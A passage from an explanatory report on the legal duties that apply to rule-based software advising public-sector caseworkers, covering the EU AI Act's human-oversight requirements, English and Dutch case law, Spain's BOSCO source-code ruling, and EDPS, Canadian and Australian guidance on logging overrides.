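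| United Kingdom | Generally, with limits for sensitive data | Lawful with safeguards, subject to those limits |

An applicant can be better off with an openly automated decision than with a caseworker who only approves the software's labels. In Austria, an applicant who received an automated decision would learn that a machine had decided and could have a person start the case again without having to give a reason. If a caseworker had only approved the label, the applicant would receive a letter in an official's name and would have to find the error before knowing what to challenge. An authority that cannot give its caseworkers time to examine files would do better to admit that the software decides, if the law allows automated decisions, and assign its officials to applicants who ask for a person.

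## Legal duties on tools that advise an official

An authority whose caseworkers really examine each file avoids the special rules on automated decisions, but it is still responsible for the tool they use. Administrative law imposes duties however the software is classified, and EU law adds more if the tool counts as artificial intelligence.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a rule model

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. One is evaluating, for a public authority, people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". Nowak (2026) quotes this entry in *AllotNet*, a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid, and points out that it covers a charity's tool only if the charity acts on an authority's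 behalf. The Utrecht income allowance fits the entry well. Remission of a local tax fits less clearly, because the city waives a debt rather than paying a benefit.

The duties apply only if the software is an "AI system", which under article 3 of the Act "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People write the rules in an eFLINT model, but the interpreter draws conclusions from them, so a lawyer can argue for or against treating the software as an AI system.

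The final text of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) supports both sides. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

There is a case for calling eFLINT an AI system. Besides machine learning, the Commission's list of AI techniques covers logic-based approaches that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, including deductive engines, knowledge bases and expert systems. eFLINT works like a deductive engine when it concludes that Alice is Bob's legal parent because someone entered her as his natural parent. Its newer interpreter passes the rules to Clingo, a general-purpose logic solver. The definition of an AI system doesn't require software to learn after deployment, and the Commission considers an expert system independent enough if it produces a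 recommendation from facts a person has typed in.

The case against counting such a tool as an AI system relies on recital 12, since a rule model contains only rules that people defined. The Commission also reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build a system. In that phase, eFLINT's interpreter infers nothing, because analysts decide how a set of facts leads to a status. The Commission adds that some systems infer in a narrow way but fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns or adjust their output by themselves. It also excludes a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula, which arguably has more independence than a tool that compares an income with a limit.

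The Commission's guidelines describe expert systems in ways that are hard to reconcile. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, and it doesn't explain the difference.

The wording on basic data processing slightly favours coverage under the Act. The Commission excludes systems that follow fixed, human-programmed rules without AI techniques such as logic-based inference. A spreadsheet that checks whether 1,600 is above 1,574 is therefore outside the Act, while a tool that chains rules about powers and duties is probably covered. Two municipalities that apply the same income limit could have different duties because they chose different programming languages. Their applicants would face the same risk of a wrong refusal,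 so a court might well prefer a reading of recital 12 that treats both tools alike.

The position changes if a language model drafts the encoding, because the rules are no longer defined "solely" by people. The European Commission looks at a system's whole life, including its development. A lawyer who checks and rewrites every generated rule could argue that this makes the rules human-defined, but no court has decided the question.

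Article 6 also exempts a system on the Annex III list from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that checks whether an application has a signature could qualify. A legal status is meant to influence the decision, so an authority would struggle to use this exception for software that reports one.

### The date

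The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. In its original form, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

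An authority that is unsure whether the Act covers its rule model would do better to build the functions that article 14 describes than to wait for a court to decide, because caseworkers need nearly all of them anyway.

### Article 14 and the caseworker's screen

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A municipality that develops its own tool is both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's word for the organisation that uses a system. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

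Under point (a), they must understand what the system can and cannot do and be able to monitor it for anomalies. For a rule model, the limits that matter are the provisions nobody encoded, the interpretation chosen where several exist, and the date of the last update. A caseworker can't spot an anomaly in one file if the same faulty rule affects every file. Counting overrides and withdrawn flags for each rule would make the anomaly visible.

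Point (b) requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an output, and the Act mentions systems that give recommendations in particular. A warning on a red button does little to keep caseworkers aware of this bias, because it appears only when they are about to disagree with the tool. Awareness may not be enough, since Green found that automation bias persisted after training. Asking caseworkers for their own view before showing them the status, in a sample of cases, would do more to counter the bias.

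Point (c) also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. The red sign in Verheijen's prototype puzzled the people who tested it, and a caseworker could easily misread "not allowed" as a duty to refuse. A screen that names the provision and the kind of obstacle would come closer to meeting this requirement.

Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A tool that warns but lets the step through fits this requirement well, as does eFLINT's practice of recording a forbidden act and its effects. A hard block fits badly, because the caseworker cannot disregard the output if the system blocks an approval letter and the office has no other way to send it.

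That does not make every block unlawful. The Act gives officials control over software but does not enlarge their legal powers, so Zandvoort's collection officer gains no right to waive the tourist tax. An authority could meet point (d) by letting the caseworker send a case to a named colleague who can decide it outside the tool, in case the rule behind the block is wrong. "Reverse" covers mistakes discovered later. The caseworker can undo a status in the file at any time, but once the letter has gone out, the law limits how far the authority can withdraw the decision.

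Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The drafters evidently had machines in mind, but the idea suits a rule model if people can switch off one rule at a time. The safe state would be "indefinite", because defaulting to "allowed" would approve everyone and greying out the buttons would hold up every applicant. In Colorado, such a switch would have sent the cancer patients' files to a person during the twenty-two months between the newspaper report on the faulty rule and its correction.

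The AI Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, as Levitina (2024) notes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. She argues that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act goes far enough, because neither sets standards for the quality of the human part of a decision. She wants organisations to assess their reviewers as well as their software, and to tell people in every case that software was involved and how much a person contributed.

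The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people when a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Under article 86, someone whom such a decision significantly harms can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rights still apply when a caseworker reviews the file, unlike those under article 22 of the GDPR.

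### The English duty to inquire

In England, a legal duty that arose from a dispute over grammar schools may require officials to ask how reliable their tools are. In 1976 the newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to turn its selective grammar schools into comprehensives. It then had to select pupils within a few months, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

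The House of Lords found the order unlawful. Under Lord Diplock's test, the minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an authority's duty to inquire extends to AI tools that advise an official. An authority that relies substantially on a recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must ask would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. This is a scholar's argument in a post of 2 December, and no court has yet adopted it.

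In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make and how far to take them. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further questions would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in 2019, in *Balajigari*, that good information matters more the wider the authority's discretion is. Paul Craig, a leading author on administrative law, doubts that such a lenient test is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can cope, because information about reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials rely on the tool.

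Huq writes mostly about AI systems that learn from data, but Lord Diplock's test does not depend on the technology. For a rule model, the duty may add little where the fault is a misreading of the statute. English courts correct errors of law directly, so an applicant could win by showing that the encoded rule was wrong, however carefully the council had tested it. The duty matters more where the rules encode policy. For example, IPIC can recommend that officials start removing someone from the country, a decision for which no statute sets a single correct answer. Huq's argument would be stronger against an official who relied on that recommendation without knowing whether anyone had checked the business rules.

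In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the statutory equality duty because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's refusal to share details for commercial reasons did not excuse the force. An authority that buys a rule model should therefore make sure the contract gives it access to the rules and the test results.

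### AERIUS and the choices inside a calculation

Dutch courts consider the problem from the citizen's point of view. The AERIUS software calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature areas. Officials used its results when deciding on permits, and environmental groups challenged a series of those permits in court.

In 2017 the Council of State ruled that authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation model AERIUS. The ruling rested on equality in court. The judges worried that the program could be a "black box" for opponents of a permit, who cannot seriously dispute a figure without seeing how the program produced it. Officials took the permit decisions, so the ruling covers software that only contributes to a decision. It is an obvious precedent for rule-based decision support because AERIUS makes calculations and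 contains no learning system that decides about people.

The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to local taxation in August 2018. Municipalities use software to estimate the property values on which they base property tax. The court held that an authority must make the data and assumptions in such a process transparent and verifiable, so that an owner can check them and dispute them with reasons.

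A municipality with a remission tool should therefore publish the choices that a reader could not find in the law, such as whether the rule model counts a holiday allowance as income, how it treats an empty field, which hardship clauses it omits, and the date from which the current limit has applied. FLINT's frames, which link each element to words in the legal text, would serve most readers better than eFLINT code. The duty also applies to choices that favour applicants, because a neighbour or competitor may want to dispute them.

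### BOSCO and the source code

In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for the *bono social*, an electricity bill discount for vulnerable consumers. BOSCO has been in use since November 2017. An electricity supplier enters details about the applicant and the household, and the program checks them against government records.

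The BOSCO program shows the supplier a green or red flag, which the supplier must follow. BOSCO therefore makes the decision, although the government's lawyers called it an auxiliary tool. The Spanish data protection authority concluded in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions within the meaning of article 22 of the GDPR. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (11 September 2025), the program can also report that it could not complete the check. It gives a reason only in that case, so someone who gets a red flag is not told the rule or the figure behind it.

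The supplier cannot help because the designers deliberately kept it from seeing sensitive records, such as whether the applicant is a victim of gender-based violence. This protects privacy, but it means that nobody dealing with the applicant in person can notice a mistake. Applicants who disagree have to complain to the consumer services without knowing what to dispute.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code in September 2018. After a ruling by the national transparency council, the ministry released a functional description and a set of test cases but withheld the source code. Civio reported in 2019 that the program contained serious errors, as it recounts in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It said that BOSCO refused the discount to eligible widows and asked large families for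 consent that the regulations did not require.

Two courts rejected Civio's request. The first thought the released documents showed that the program worked correctly and saw no basis for the alleged errors. The second relied on a government report, which warned, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), that attackers who knew the code might mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or access tax records.

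The Supreme Court held that Civio needed the code to find out whether the widows had been refused by mistake, a question the court did not decide itself. A functional description sets out what a program is supposed to do, so readers cannot use it to check whether the instructions match the regulations. The judges also noted that an error in an automatic system multiplies, and that such errors are hard to detect when the program gives no reasons. The court ruled that the state's copyright in BOSCO could not outweigh the public interest in this case. On security, it reasoned that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and pointed to Spain's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

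Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) introduces an English translation of the judgment and presents it as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The judges were more cautious about code, writing that transparency may *sometimes* require access to it. They weighed the interests in this one case, in which the program decided about a social right and gave no reasons.

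If a caseworker using an advisory tool examines the file and explains the refusal, a court might find that the published choices are enough. But the judges had no doubt that software is public information under Spain's transparency law, although the ministry had at first argued that source code is not. Anyone can therefore request the code of an advisory tool too, and the authority has to show a concrete harm to refuse. The reasoning about descriptions applies just as strongly to advisory tools, since Colorado's rules also differed from the law they were supposed to implement. An authority can prepare by keeping the rule model in files separate from passwords, database connections and personal data, so that it can release the rules without exposing anything an attacker could use. eFLINT suits this because it already separates the legal rules from the screen.

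### Guidance that asks for logged overrides

Few of these duties mention a log of overrides, but official guidance increasingly does. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment for EU institutions and does not determine whether they comply with the law. Its general part covers recommendations as well as decisions, and a municipality could use most of it.

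Under the checklist, organisations should record and analyse all overrides, track override frequency and the rate at which reviewers detect errors, and audit a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, covering both positive and negative outcomes. For an office with 10,000 decisions a year, auditing 10% at ten minutes a file would take about 167 hours a year.

For decisions with serious effects, two people should review each case independently, and the organisation should document how often they agree, which an override count does not show. If two caseworkers often differ on whether care costs are a special circumstance, the policy rule is probably unclear. If they never differ, they may both be following the label, so the agreement rate means little unless each decides without seeing the other's answer.

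The EDPS also suggests measures that resemble researchers' proposals, including a maximum workload for each shift, regular tests of how staff decide without the system, and planted errors where these cannot harm anyone. It says reviewers should have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systematic fault. This goes further than the AI Act's stop button because it also protects the person who stops the system.

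The EDPS recommends showing a confidence score with each output, but this fits a rule model poorly. eFLINT computes a status without any probability, and an invented percentage would mislead caseworkers. Showing "indefinite" conveys uncertainty better. In its 2025 report, the EDPS describes a welfare system that should alert a person and hand over the case when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. A rule model can do that by not computing a status.

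The EDPS also says that organisations should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. An override counter would count forty corrections of the same wrong limit the same way as forty justified exceptions among thousands of remission decisions, although the corrections show that the tool is defective and the exceptions hardly do.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers, including rules-based systems, whether or not the technology counts as AI. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. In the questionnaire, the department also reports whether staff can override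 the system and whether the department logs the overrides. A "yes" to either question counts in the department's favour, even if nobody reads the log.

Australia has guidance written for rule-based tools. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, published principles for expert systems in government and warned agencies against automating discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's better practice guide includes checks on whether the system generates a full audit trail and whether each key decision point links to the relevant legislation, policy or procedure. The Amsterdam tool would not meet the second check.

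Australia's experience also shows that voluntary rules can fail, because the Council's principles were more than ten years old when Robodebt began. The royal commission on the scheme recommended a legal framework in 2023, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower change to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions about people they make with computer programs that use personal information. The duty covers a program that does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so an authority cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision.

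### Matching the duties to the tool

Software cannot supply the competence, authority and time that reviewers should have according to the AI Act and the EDPS. Specific parts of the tool could largely meet the other duties.

| Duty | Part of the tool that could meet it |
|---|---|
| Let the overseer understand the output (AI Act, article 14) | A status that names the obstacle, the provision and the interpretation chosen |
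| Guard against automation bias (article 14) | A question about the caseworker's own view before the status appears, in a sample of cases |
| Let the overseer disregard or reverse the output (article 14) | A warning that lets the step through, and a route to a colleague for blocked steps |
| Allow a safe stop (article 14) | A switch that makes one suspect rule return "indefinite" |
| Inquire into reliability (*Tameside*, on Huq's argument) | Test results, and confirmed and withdrawn violation flags for each rule |
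| Publish choices, data and assumptions (AERIUS) | A public version of the rule model with notes on each interpretation |
| Let outsiders check the code (BOSCO) | Rule files that contain no personal data or security settings |
| Record and analyse overrides (EDPS, Canada) | The recorded motivation, and the label with which a reviewer closes the flag |
| Link decision points to the law (Australia) | A source reference stored with every rule |
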